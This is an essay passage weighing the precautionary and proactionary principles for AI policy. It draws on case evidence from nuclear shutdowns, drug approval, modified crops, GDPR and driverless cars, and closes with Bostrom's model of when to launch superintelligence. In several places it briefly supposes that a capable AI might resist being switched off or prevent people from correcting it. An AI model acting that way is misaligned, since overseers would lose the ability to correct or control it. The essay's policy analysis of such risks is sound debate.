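In January 2026 More debated AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was once a fellow member of the Extropians mailing list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose reporter openly takes the pro-AI side, More stressed the danger of going without artificial general intelligence. He argued that ageing is killing everyone now alive and that AI could help to stop it. This fits his triage rule, since ageing is a proven threat and AI takeover isn't. In Mindplex's account he spoke of the "extinction" of every living person, but extinction differs importantly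 from deaths from old age, which leave a society behind.

### Kelly's version: keep testing and correcting

In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium, *Wired* founder Kevin Kelly cut More's ten rules to five: anticipate, assess continuously, rank risks, compensate quickly for harm, and redirect technologies rather than ban them.

Kelly bases his case on what he calls second-order effects, which appear only once a technology is common. People who tested the first cars worried that the engine might explode or the brakes might fail. The greater harms turned out to be pollution, high-speed crashes that killed other people, and long commutes. Testing a single car would not have revealed these. Users also keep changing a technology and combining it with others, so nobody can ever declare it "proven safe". Kelly concludes that testing must continue for as long as the technology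 exists.

He wants forecasts, simulations and controlled experiments, and he says people should minimise known problems from the start. His argument is a good reason to monitor AI after its release, and someone who worries about AI could accept most of it.

Continuous testing protects people only if they can correct the problems it finds, and the AI safety argument is that a sufficiently capable system might prevent them from doing so. Kelly considers a world of "extremely smart autonomous technology" and suggests that people would act as its parents, guiding it toward healthy jobs and good values, but he assumes that they would still be able to guide it.

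Kelly's shorter list also removes the parts of More's text that help the safety side. He still ranks known and proven threats above hypothetical ones but drops More's priority for irreversible impacts. A regulator who followed The Technium would therefore give AI extinction a lower priority than one who followed More would.

Kelly reports that most of the bans he reviewed only displaced a technology for a time, to another place or another use. Bans on genetically modified crops, for example, moved the crops to other continents. He would rather find a better use for a harmful technology, as when people stop spraying DDT on crops and use it in homes against malaria. This is an argument against a permanent ban on AI. It is a weaker argument against a pause, because supporters of a pause only want time, but it is stronger if development moves to a country that takes less care.

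### Fuller's version: risk as a public duty

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, gives the state a much larger role. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview about his book *The Proactionary Imperative*, he says that the proactionary principle should govern innovation in general, with precaution as a side constraint. Anyone wanting to enforce precaution in a particular case would bear the burden of proof. He describes this as roughly the opposite of EU law.

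Fuller thinks citizens have a "right" or even a "duty" to be active in science, which in practice would often mean serving as research subjects. He discusses an experiment in which Facebook manipulated the emotional responses of 700,000 users through their news feeds, and considers the resulting scandal mainly a problem of rhetoric. He guesses that most users would have welcomed the research if the company had told them they could use the results.

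Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, describe Fuller's proposal for a welfare state that rewards people for taking risks and protects citizens from the bad consequences. Fuller wants the state in charge partly because he doesn't trust corporations to pursue anything beyond profit. A libertarian such as Thierer could hardly accept giving the state that role, although both men defend the same principle.

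Compensation is central to Fuller's version. He says proactionaries think of compensating for damage that supporters of precaution would see as an irreversible loss. He admits that his side needs to be clearer about what adequate compensation would be. No compensation would be possible for extinction, and citizens who disliked the experiment could not withdraw from it. Fuller answers that a species that fails to change in a changing world will also die out. Like Deutsch's similar argument, this leaves open which changes are worth the risk.

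### Thierer's default and its exceptions

Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that if precaution becomes the default, people will get fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he applies this argument to AI. He treats the proactionary principle, the innovation principle and permissionless innovation as names for one idea, that the law should presume innovations innocent until proven guilty.

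Thierer's main reason is that people learn by trial and error. Rules written in advance may restrict things that would never have done harm and miss harms that nobody foresaw. He would rely mostly on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law after the fact. He adds that regulators seldom correct their own mistakes. In a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. More's renewal rule addresses the same problem.

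Thierer quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who describes mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". His argument depends on mistakes being correctable, and he makes exceptions. In the 2022 essay, he says regulators should impose the most extreme controls only when the potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". In the R Street Institute's later *Weekend Interview*, he repeats most of the list but joins the conditions with "and" instead of "or".

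| Thierer's condition | Does AI extinction meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Highly probable | Disputed |
| Tangible | Disputed; nothing of the kind has happened |
| Immediate | Disputed; some warnings concern the next few years |
| Irreversible | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Yes |
| Directly threatening to life and limb (2022 only) | Yes |

If the conditions are joined by "or", human extinction from AI easily qualifies. But so do cars and kitchen knives, which threaten life and limb, and Thierer plainly doesn't want extreme controls on those. The 2022 sentence is best read as a minimum requirement, so extreme controls need at least one of the conditions, but meeting one isn't always enough. If the conditions are joined by "and", only people who already believe extinction is likely and close would say it qualifies.

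In 2022 he wrote that "killer robots", or autonomous weapons, clearly meet the test and that some police uses of profiling algorithms may already meet it. Biased profiling does serious harm, but it isn't a catastrophe on the scale of a war, so he can't have required every condition at that point. He noted that people often describe such technologies as existential risks, but he did not mention AI escaping human control.

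In the R Street Institute interview, Thierer again gives weaponised robots as an example of a genuinely harmful technology. He also attacks proposals to limit computing power as a "war on computation" and disputes the idea that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous. His 2022 wording leaves room for an exception for AI catastrophe, but he makes none in either text. He also expects critics to prove a risk with a cost-benefit analysis, which they can't do if they can't estimate the risk's probability.

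### ITIF's innovation principle

In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of ITIF published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Thierer quotes their definition of the innovation principle, which holds that "the vast majority of new innovations are beneficial and pose little risk" and that governments should therefore encourage them.

The premise is probably true, and it is a sensible starting point when nothing else is known about an innovation. But that doesn't make allowing every innovation the best policy, because the rare harmful one may do more damage than the others do good. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 innovations of some kind are harmless, that wrongly blocking one costs $2 billion, and that wrongly allowing a harmful one costs $3 trillion. Kaivanto's ratio is then (0.999 × 2) ÷ (0.001 × 3,000), or about 0.67, so if no study could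 tell the harmful ones apart, the regulator should block them all, even though the vast majority are beneficial.

Regulators of frontier AI also have more to consider than the average record of past inventions. Some of the people building it say it could kill everyone. They may be wrong, but a regulator would have to examine their reasons, and a general fact about innovation is no substitute for that.

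In 2015, Castro and his ITIF colleague Alan McQuinn also argued that innovators who expect punishment for every mistake will be less bold in developing the next thing. Thierer quotes this in support of his default, but it also applies to the lawsuits he relies on, since a company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has the same reason to hold back. If courts are lenient to keep companies bold, they weaken the remedy that was supposed to replace prior approval.

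### How much to know before acting

Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles occupy different parts of one scale, because both sides want some knowledge before acting and neither demands all of it. They consider it misleading to contrast the principles by whether knowledge must come before action. In a metaphor they adapt from More to illustrate that contrast, precaution means inspecting the seeds before anyone sows them, while the proactionary principle means inspecting the flowers afterwards. More can present the principles as opposites only because he describes precaution in its most extreme form.

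The texts mostly support this. Max More writes that being proactive involves "not only anticipating before acting, but learning by acting". Kevin Kelly wants forecasts, and Adam Thierer accepts strict controls on some weapons. On the other side, the European Commission's guidance on precaution calls for cost-benefit analysis and continued monitoring of the science.

What the knowledge is about also matters. Holbrook and Briggle discuss hydraulic fracturing, which engineers first tried on a Kansas gas well in 1947, with poor results. In 1949 companies treated 332 wells, and average production rose by 75%. The engineers were learning whether the technique increased output, not what the chemicals might do to groundwater. An AI company can likewise know a great deal about how well its model writes software and very little about whether the model would resist being switched off.

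Holbrook and Briggle doubt that any principle can determine a decision by itself. An environmentalist and a venture capitalist could both be precautionary about fracking, one to prevent pollution and the other a loss on the investment. Their view would explain why More's rules can support opposite policies on AI. But More offers his principle as a decision process, so the conflict between its clauses is a defect.

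Their idea of a single scale works less well when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company and a regulator have run every test they can think of on a new model, and the results are ambiguous. Under More's rule the company may go ahead, and under the strong form of precaution it must wait. Since both parties know the same things, this disagreement is only about who bears the burden of proof.

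Holbrook and Briggle would replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk". The two sides would discuss who should pay to reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which harms, and who should repair them. For fracking, this could produce a workable bargain, since a drilling company can pay for a groundwater study and compensate a landowner. A risk of extinction from AI falls on everyone, including people who get no say in the bargain, and nobody could repair the harm. The parties could still agree on who pays for safety research, but that would not settle whether to build the system.

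Kelly and Fuller believe that some knowledge comes only from using a technology in the world, which raises a further problem for the single scale. If they are right, more study beforehand can't supply that knowledge, but a limited trial might. Both sides could accept a trial if it revealed the danger while the potential harm was still small. If the danger appeared only in widespread use, someone would have to choose between deploying the technology widely without that knowledge and not doing so at all.

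## How precaution might cause stagnation, and the evidence

Progress advocates believe that regulators deciding whether to grant permission usually refuse, and that over decades the refusals add up to stagnation. They blame regulators' incentives more than the wording of the precautionary principle. This fits Sunstein's observation that regulators apply the principle mostly to the risks they notice.

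### The chain from blame to stagnation

*The Invisible Graveyard*, an essay in the human progress newsletter Risk & Progress, uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its main example. The title refers to people who die of their disease while a good drug is delayed, say by five years. Their families may never learn that a treatment was on its way, whereas doctors can identify the people a new drug injures and newspapers can print their names.

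Officials therefore get blamed for approving a bad drug but rarely for delaying a good one. Bhatti makes the same complaint about the EU in *Wake up, Europe. It's Time to Get Serious About Innovation*, writing that "stifling innovation carries no political cost" there. Her example is a wastewater treatment that could have helped the environment and the economy. The European Commission knew that gaps in its regulations were blocking the treatment but left them in place because the technology wasn't entirely free of risk.

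Rules also tighten after a disaster and seldom loosen. In the late 1930s, an American company killed many people by selling an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous chemical. Congress responded in 1938 by making the FDA review new drugs for safety, but it gave the agency only 60 days, after which approval was automatic. Then thalidomide, a sedative that European doctors gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress extended the review to 180 days, ended automatic approval and required evidence that a drug is effective, in addition to being safe. Risk & Progress calls this response irrational, because thalidomide's problem was safety and the FDA had already kept it off the American market.

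As approval gets more expensive, companies stop trying to develop new products, and some drugs and devices never get funded. In a 1988 passage quoted in Reason's *The Luddites' Veto*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described the demand for safety in advance as "trial without error". He argued that when trying new things costs more, people try fewer of them, so nobody learns from experience which ones are safe, and older hazards that new products might have replaced go on doing harm.

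The step about blame has clear exceptions. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the next few years the agency created quicker routes to approval. Patients can blame an agency for delaying a drug they know about, but not one that nobody has invented yet. The imbalance in blame may therefore be especially bad for a general-purpose technology such as AI, since nobody can yet say who would benefit from many of its future uses.

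It is harder to show that all this has caused stagnation. Risk & Progress cites an estimate that the growth of federal regulation after 1949 slowed American economic growth by two percentage points a year, so that by 2005 the economy was about a third of the size it could have been. The arithmetic is right, since 1.02 to the power of 56 is about 3. But the economy grew by roughly 3.5% a year over that period, so the estimate implies that it would otherwise have grown by about 5.5% a year for more than half a century. That would be extraordinary for a country that was already the richest in the world. The essay illustrates the growth of regulation with the length of the Code of Federal Regulations, which rose from about 10,000 pages in 1950 to 190,000 in 2022. But the Code also covers matters like farm subsidies and government purchasing, so its length is a poor measure of precaution.

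Some of the essay's examples also suggest a motive other than caution. About 30% of American jobs now require a licence, up from 5% in 1950, and new licensing rules usually exempt people already in the trade. Risk & Progress concludes that licences often serve to protect those people from competition. If so, many of these rules would exist even without the precautionary principle.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

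Studies of single decisions are more convincing than figures for a whole economy. Some of the best are about nuclear power, which Japan and Germany cut back after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011.

Japan eventually stopped all its reactors and burned fossil fuels instead, which raised the price of electricity. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi followed the consequences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, which let the economists separate the effect of price from other changes. People who paid more used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. The study attributes about 1,280 deaths to higher prices between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, where 28% of the population lived. (Risk & Progress wrongly puts all 1,280 in a single winter.)

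Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with those from the accident. When they wrote, nobody had directly attributed a death to radiation, although projections put the eventual total at 130. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, for a total of 1,362. The deaths in the 21 cities fall slightly short of that number. If the rest of the country responded as the cities did, the shutdown killed about 4,600 people within four years, more than the accident did.

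This is an odd comparison, because closing reactors after Fukushima could only prevent future accidents. The harm from the shutdown should be compared with the harm from those accidents. The critics' case still holds on that comparison. If the shutdown caused roughly 1,100 deaths a year, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 14 months to save as many lives as it took, and Japan had had one such accident in 45 years of commercial nuclear power. A short closure to check whether other plants could withstand a tsunami would be much easier to defend than one that lasted for years.

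Most of the deaths from the accident also came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. Some evacuation was surely sensible, but anyone who counts all 1,232 deaths against nuclear power is blaming the technology for deaths that the evacuation caused.

Germany closed almost half of its nuclear capacity within a few months and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what this cost by comparing each German power station's predicted output with and without the closures. They made the predictions with a machine-learning model trained on hourly records of each plant's output and data on demand, weather and fuel prices.

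Jarvis (2020), in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, gives the fullest account of the results. The model predicts hourly output only roughly, but it explains about 96% of the variation in plants' average output over a year. Between March 2011 and the end of 2019, the closures cut nuclear output by 56 terawatt-hours a year, or about 40%. Hard coal supplied 17 more terawatt-hours a year, net imports 14, and lignite and gas about 6 each. Wind and solar supplied another 15, but the researchers assumed this increase rather than estimating it from the data. The extra coal smoke killed about 700 people a year, and hard coal caused three quarters of those deaths.

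The estimates of the phase-out's harm have fallen since the first draft, which gave 1,100 deaths and a cost of $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* reported those figures in January 2020. By the end of that year, Jarvis's central estimate was about €3 billion, with a range of €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion depending on the value assigned to a life and how much the closures encouraged wind and solar. The published article, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), gives €3 billion to €8 billion.

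Even a cost of €3 billion a year is hard to justify. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, or about €175 billion. The German closures would break even if they prevented an accident that expensive about every 60 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years with two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the eleven reactors Germany had closed by 2019 would be expected to have one about every 640 years. A newer preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also uses hourly generation data and finds that the closures led to avoidable carbon emissions.

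The German case supports the first two steps of the chain. In a 2015 survey, 81% of residents favoured the phase-out. Jarvis suggests that people overestimate both the likelihood of a nuclear accident and how many people it would kill, while deaths from air pollution get less attention. The phase-out also raised profits at lignite and hard coal plants by about €0.4 billion a year. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil fuel plants, which probably softened their opposition.

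But these studies measure the harm from giving up a mature technology. Engineers had decades of operating records for the reactors, and the alternative was coal, whose harm to health was also well known, so a regulator could have compared the two in 2011. Nobody has that kind of record for an AI system more capable than any yet built, so the studies are better evidence about how regulators neglect known harms than about what they should do when the risk is unknown.

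### Drug approval can be too strict or too lax

Medicine provides a test of whether regulators generally lean toward caution. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked how strict the statistical standard for a new drug should be. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. Trials are also usually large enough to give an effective drug an 80% chance of passing. Medicine took both numbers from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where mistakes have quite different consequences.

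The two researchers estimated the harm from each mistake. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without any benefit, and rejecting a useful one leaves them with their disease. The model also counts the harm to people who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. The researchers measured harm as lost health, based on a national study of how much harm each disease did in the United States in 2010. For 25 of the 30 leading causes of death, they then calculated the trial size and pass mark that would minimise the expected harm.

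| Disease | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Useless drugs approved per 1,000 tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 279 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 166 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | 81 |
| Usual standard, any disease | 2.5% | 25 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 12 |

Only about 1% of patients with the most advanced stage of pancreatic cancer live for five years, so missing a drug that works would hurt them much more than taking one that fails. The usual standard is much too strict for them. Prostate cancer is less deadly, so side effects matter more, and the usual standard is slightly too lax.

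These thresholds come from the 2015 working paper, which later became a journal article by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019). The thresholds depend on strong assumptions. The model treats every useless drug as having side effects, which makes approval look more dangerous than it often is. It also leaves out how companies would respond. If more than a quarter of useless drugs for a disease could pass, companies might test many more useless drugs, and doctors would struggle to tell which of the approved ones worked.

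The results still support a good part of the progress advocates' complaint, since the FDA's standard is far too cautious for some of the worst diseases. They don't support the claim that regulators always err toward caution. Montazerhodjat and Lo also note that the FDA has four programmes for speeding up drugs for serious conditions, so rules sometimes loosen, although no change in the statistical standard appears in their published descriptions.

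### Golden Rice and other modified crops

Genetically modified crops are the clearest case of regulators invoking the precautionary principle by name. Reason cites a 2014 review of many studies, which found that the crops had cut pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%. The gains were larger in poor countries than in rich ones, so European governments, which kept most of these crops out, gave up less than poorer countries would have by doing the same.

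Critics often cite Golden Rice, which scientists modified to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in countries where people eat mainly rice. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, studied the delay in introducing the rice in India. They used a real-options model, which assigns a value to waiting when a decision is hard to reverse and more information may arrive. They calculated that waiting made sense only if the government believed the rice had hidden costs of at least $199 million a year for about a decade. They estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years because of the delay.

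The estimate makes the doubtful assumption that the rice was ready in the early 2000s and only regulation held it back. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists didn't announce a much richer one until 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into local varieties, and one leading candidate yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials. Some of the lost life-years were therefore due to unfinished plant breeding.

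The Philippine case supports the critics more directly. The government approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024, citing the lack of scientific certainty about the rice's safety. By then breeding was no longer the obstacle. The court applied something close to strong precaution to a food that regulators had already judged as safe as ordinary rice.

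### Apps, chatbots and driverless cars

Software is closer to AI, and the evidence there is mostly about companies that withdraw products or don't launch them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half.

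The fall in new apps matters more than the disappearances, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. If half as many developers try, the market loses some future successes along with the failures. The economists used a model of supply and demand to estimate that loss, and found that in the long run the law cuts the value consumers get from apps by about a third. That figure excludes any gains in privacy. The GDPR is also a law about rights over personal data, and only parts of it are precautionary, so the study is better evidence about the cost of compliance than about the precautionary principle.

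Italy came closer to a precautionary ban on AI. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose.

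A later version of the study weakens the result. It covers more than 36,000 programmers and measures the quality as well as the quantity of their code. The two economists found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The ban was a nuisance, but it probably did little lasting damage. The authority lifted it after OpenAI added privacy notices and let users object to the use of their data. This is the only case here where a regulator corrected a restriction within weeks, partly because the product still existed and a company was eager to bring it back.

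The EU's AI Act is broader than either measure, but its first prohibitions applied only in February 2025, so there has been little time to measure its long-run effects on innovation. Forecasts are a poor substitute for those measurements. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that published Bhatti's article, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The prediction relied on figures from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, whose researchers replied that the Center had applied a worst-case cost for high-risk systems to AI spending in general. Bhatti uses broader evidence, such as the fact that no European company founded in the past 50 years is worth more than €100 billion. Regulation may be part of the reason, but European companies also face divided national markets and a shortage of venture capital.

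Driverless cars test the last step of the chain, because much of the evidence for their safety could only come from driving them. Reason reports that in 2022, 44% of Americans thought widespread use of driverless cars would be bad for society and 26% thought it would be good. Some American states still let companies put the cars on the road in stages, first with a human at the wheel and later without one in limited areas.

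By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared their crash rates with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, although the company publishes its crash data. The mileage was too small to show whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance.

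Banning the cars until someone proved them safe would have prevented most of this learning, as Wildavsky predicted. But California didn't follow Thierer's default either, because it required permits at each stage. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Despite a great deal of public anger, the state suspended only Cruise's driverless permits, and Waymo kept operating.

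The staged approach worked because a driverless car that fails can injure only the people near it. The first few thousand miles put a few people at risk, and regulators learned something useful from those miles about the next million. As with any limited trial, the early stages couldn't have revealed a danger that appears only in widespread use.

### Cases where caution paid, or would have

Critics of precaution picked most of these cases. The Japanese study first appeared with a warning about the precautionary principle in its title, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a summary. In 2021 a journal published it as "The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production", a more modest description of its findings. The calculations may be sound, but a collection of harmful restrictions can't show how often restrictions are mistaken.

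The evidence should also include thalidomide, which harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world but few in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data. She didn't know that the drug caused birth defects, but she refused to approve it because the company hadn't shown that it was safe. Progress advocates object to that burden of proof, yet even Risk & Progress calls her refusal prudent.

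Too little caution caused the harm from leaded petrol and asbestos. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Several public health scientists warned that it would poison people slowly, but in 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study, which the government left largely to the industry. The United States didn't begin to phase out the lead until the 1970s. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each.

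Lead also raises a problem for the idea that people will learn from experience and correct their mistakes. The British chemist David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can't foresee a technology's social effects while it is new and easy to control, and that by the time the effects are visible, society depends on it too much to change it easily. Reason mocks his predictions, fairly, because he expected modern farming to end in collapse and world cereal production has more than doubled since. Still, his argument describes leaded petrol well. By the time the evidence was overwhelming, car engines, refineries and a profitable industry had adapted to lead.

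Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as regulation against something harmless. They judged that only four were real false alarms, including the American campaign against swine flu in 1976 and the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. The European Environment Agency, which favours precaution, published the review, so the review's bias is the opposite of the critics'. Its test is also too narrow to answer the progress advocates, because it leaves out harm caused by precautions against real dangers. Radiation is dangerous, so Germany's nuclear phase-out wouldn't count as a false alarm, however many people died from the smoke of the coal burned instead.

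Neither side, then, has a fair sample, which would start from a list of regulatory decisions compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. The evidence shows that restrictions can cause hundreds of deaths a year with little public protest, and that the lack of a restriction can harm millions of people for decades, but it doesn't show which happens more often.

A later government can lift a mistaken restriction because the society that made the mistake still exists, which may not be true after the harms that worry safety advocates. Japan began to restart reactors in 2015, and a Philippine court or legislature could allow Golden Rice again. Lifting a rule doesn't bring back the people who died under it or the reactors that were demolished, and some lost abilities return slowly.

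### Delaying use and delaying the frontier

Nearly all of these restrictions applied to technologies that already existed or were close to finished. Germany closed working reactors, Italy suspended a chatbot people were already using, and the GDPR led to the removal of apps from an app store. A rule that kept hospitals from using today's AI models would be similar, and these studies give good reason to worry about it.

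A pause on frontier AI would temporarily stop companies from training more capable models, but people could keep using existing ones. The only benefit lost would be what the newer models would have added.

Today's models could also keep producing gains for years, because businesses take a long time to learn how to use a new technology. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Much of the productivity gain came later still, once owners had redesigned their factories around the motors. Better motors would have helped, but most factories weren't yet using the ones already on sale.

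An invented example shows how the two delays compare. Suppose that today's AI models will eventually produce benefits of $100 billion a year, once everyone has learned to use them, and that the next generation will add $50 billion a year. Delaying a stream of benefits by two years costs about two years of its full value, however gradually the benefits build up. So, ignoring discounting:

cost of delaying the use of today's models = 2 × $100 billion = $200 billion

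cost of delaying the next generation = 2 × $50 billion = $100 billion

In this example, delaying the next generation of models costs less only because those models add less than the current ones. If they added $300 billion a year, a two-year delay would cost $600 billion. Progress advocates who expect advanced AI to cure ageing would put the cost far higher and count it in lives. Because people would lose these gains even if they kept today's models, safety advocates have to argue either that the next models would add less than their supporters expect or that the danger outweighs the gain.

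American nuclear power is probably the closest example in these sources of a delayed frontier technology. According to Risk & Progress, the United States built 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 and has added only two since, both after 2020. As a result, it runs older, less safe reactors for longer. Stopping at the frontier can do this kind of harm because newer versions of a technology are often safer. The two new reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about seven years longer than planned and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because few American companies still knew how to build one.

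The essay blames the slump on cautious regulators who reacted to events such as the Three Mile Island accident. But that accident happened in 1979, and by the essay's own dates the building boom had already ended. Utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they expected and construction costs were rising. Regulation contributed to those costs, but it wasn't the only cause of the slump.

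AI also differs from nuclear power in that a company that stops training larger models can keep correcting the faults in its current ones, whereas a country that stops building reactors can't easily turn its old ones into safer designs. A pause in AI would therefore preserve existing hazards less than the nuclear slump did, unless only a more capable model could fix those faults.

As a compromise, a government could make it easier to use existing models in medicine, for instance by approving diagnostic tools faster when the disease is deadly, while restricting the training of much more capable systems. This would address the complaints with the best evidence, which are that regulators delay known benefits out of habit. Even Risk & Progress says precaution may make sense where risks are "systemic and broadly existential".

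Rules that limit the use of AI can also slow frontier research, because companies pay for that research partly with what they expect to earn from its products. A long pause in frontier development could in turn reduce investment in applications if developers no longer expected better models to build on. The size of these effects would depend on how long investors expected the pause to last. A six-month pause would probably change few of their plans, but one with no end date could change most of them.

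## Weighing the lives lost to delay against the risk of extinction

Pausing frontier AI leads to deaths if the delayed models would have saved lives. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder."

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, the assumption most favorable to Andreessen, delaying it by a year would lead to 62 million deaths. But if that year lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.76 percentage points, the delay would also save 62 million lives on average. Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on how much safer it would make AI, which Andreessen does not estimate.

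In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the same daily figure and does try to weigh the lives lost to delay against the risk of extinction. His working paper is the most careful version of the argument, although he isn't part of the progress movement and much of his earlier work put safety ahead of speed. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He leaves future generations for later work and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. The abstract reached progress advocates through a Marginal Revolution post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, which reprinted it without comment.

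Other writers have compared building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will eventually die, so going without superintelligence isn't safe for them either.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between a life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. If the launch goes well, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would live another 1,400 years on average, because ageing would no longer raise their risk.

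Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever p is below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for changes in how good life is:

p < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If the death rate stays constant at m, people live 1/m more years on average, so they can expect q/m quality-weighted years. Launching is better when (1 − p) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, and rearranging this gives the condition.

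The 97% limit assumes that m0 is 1/40, m1 is 1/1,400 and quality of life is equal in both cases. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

Few people want either option. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration against superintelligence, seem to favour building it eventually. People mostly disagree about how long to wait.

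### How long to wait

Suppose that safety research lowers p by a proportion r each year. To benefit from a successful launch, a person has to survive the wait, and then the launch has to go well. Waiting a little longer raises the chance that it goes well, which is 1 − p, at a proportional rate of r × p ÷ (1 − p). It lowers the chance of surviving the wait at the rate m0. So it is worth waiting as long as

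r × p ÷ (1 − p) > m0

Bostrom's model also counts the years people live while they wait. Those years are few compared with 1,400, so this simplified version gives nearly the same answer.

With a starting risk of 30%, safety progress of 20% a year and a death rate of 2.5%, the left side is 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 8.6%. This is above the death rate, so people should wait. The left side shrinks as the risk falls, and it reaches 2.5% after about five years, when the risk is about 11%. Bostrom's full formula also gives 5.0 years, with a risk of about 10% at launch. If the starting risk and the rate of safety progress are both 10%, the left side is 1.1%, which is below the death rate, and people should launch immediately under both versions.

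The table follows the first example for longer waits.

| Wait | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 5 years | 10% | 88% | 80% |
| 10 years | 3% | 78% | 75% |
| 20 years | 0.3% | 61% | 60% |

Waiting 20 years would make the launch about a hundred times safer, but at this death rate, almost four in ten people now alive would have died by then.

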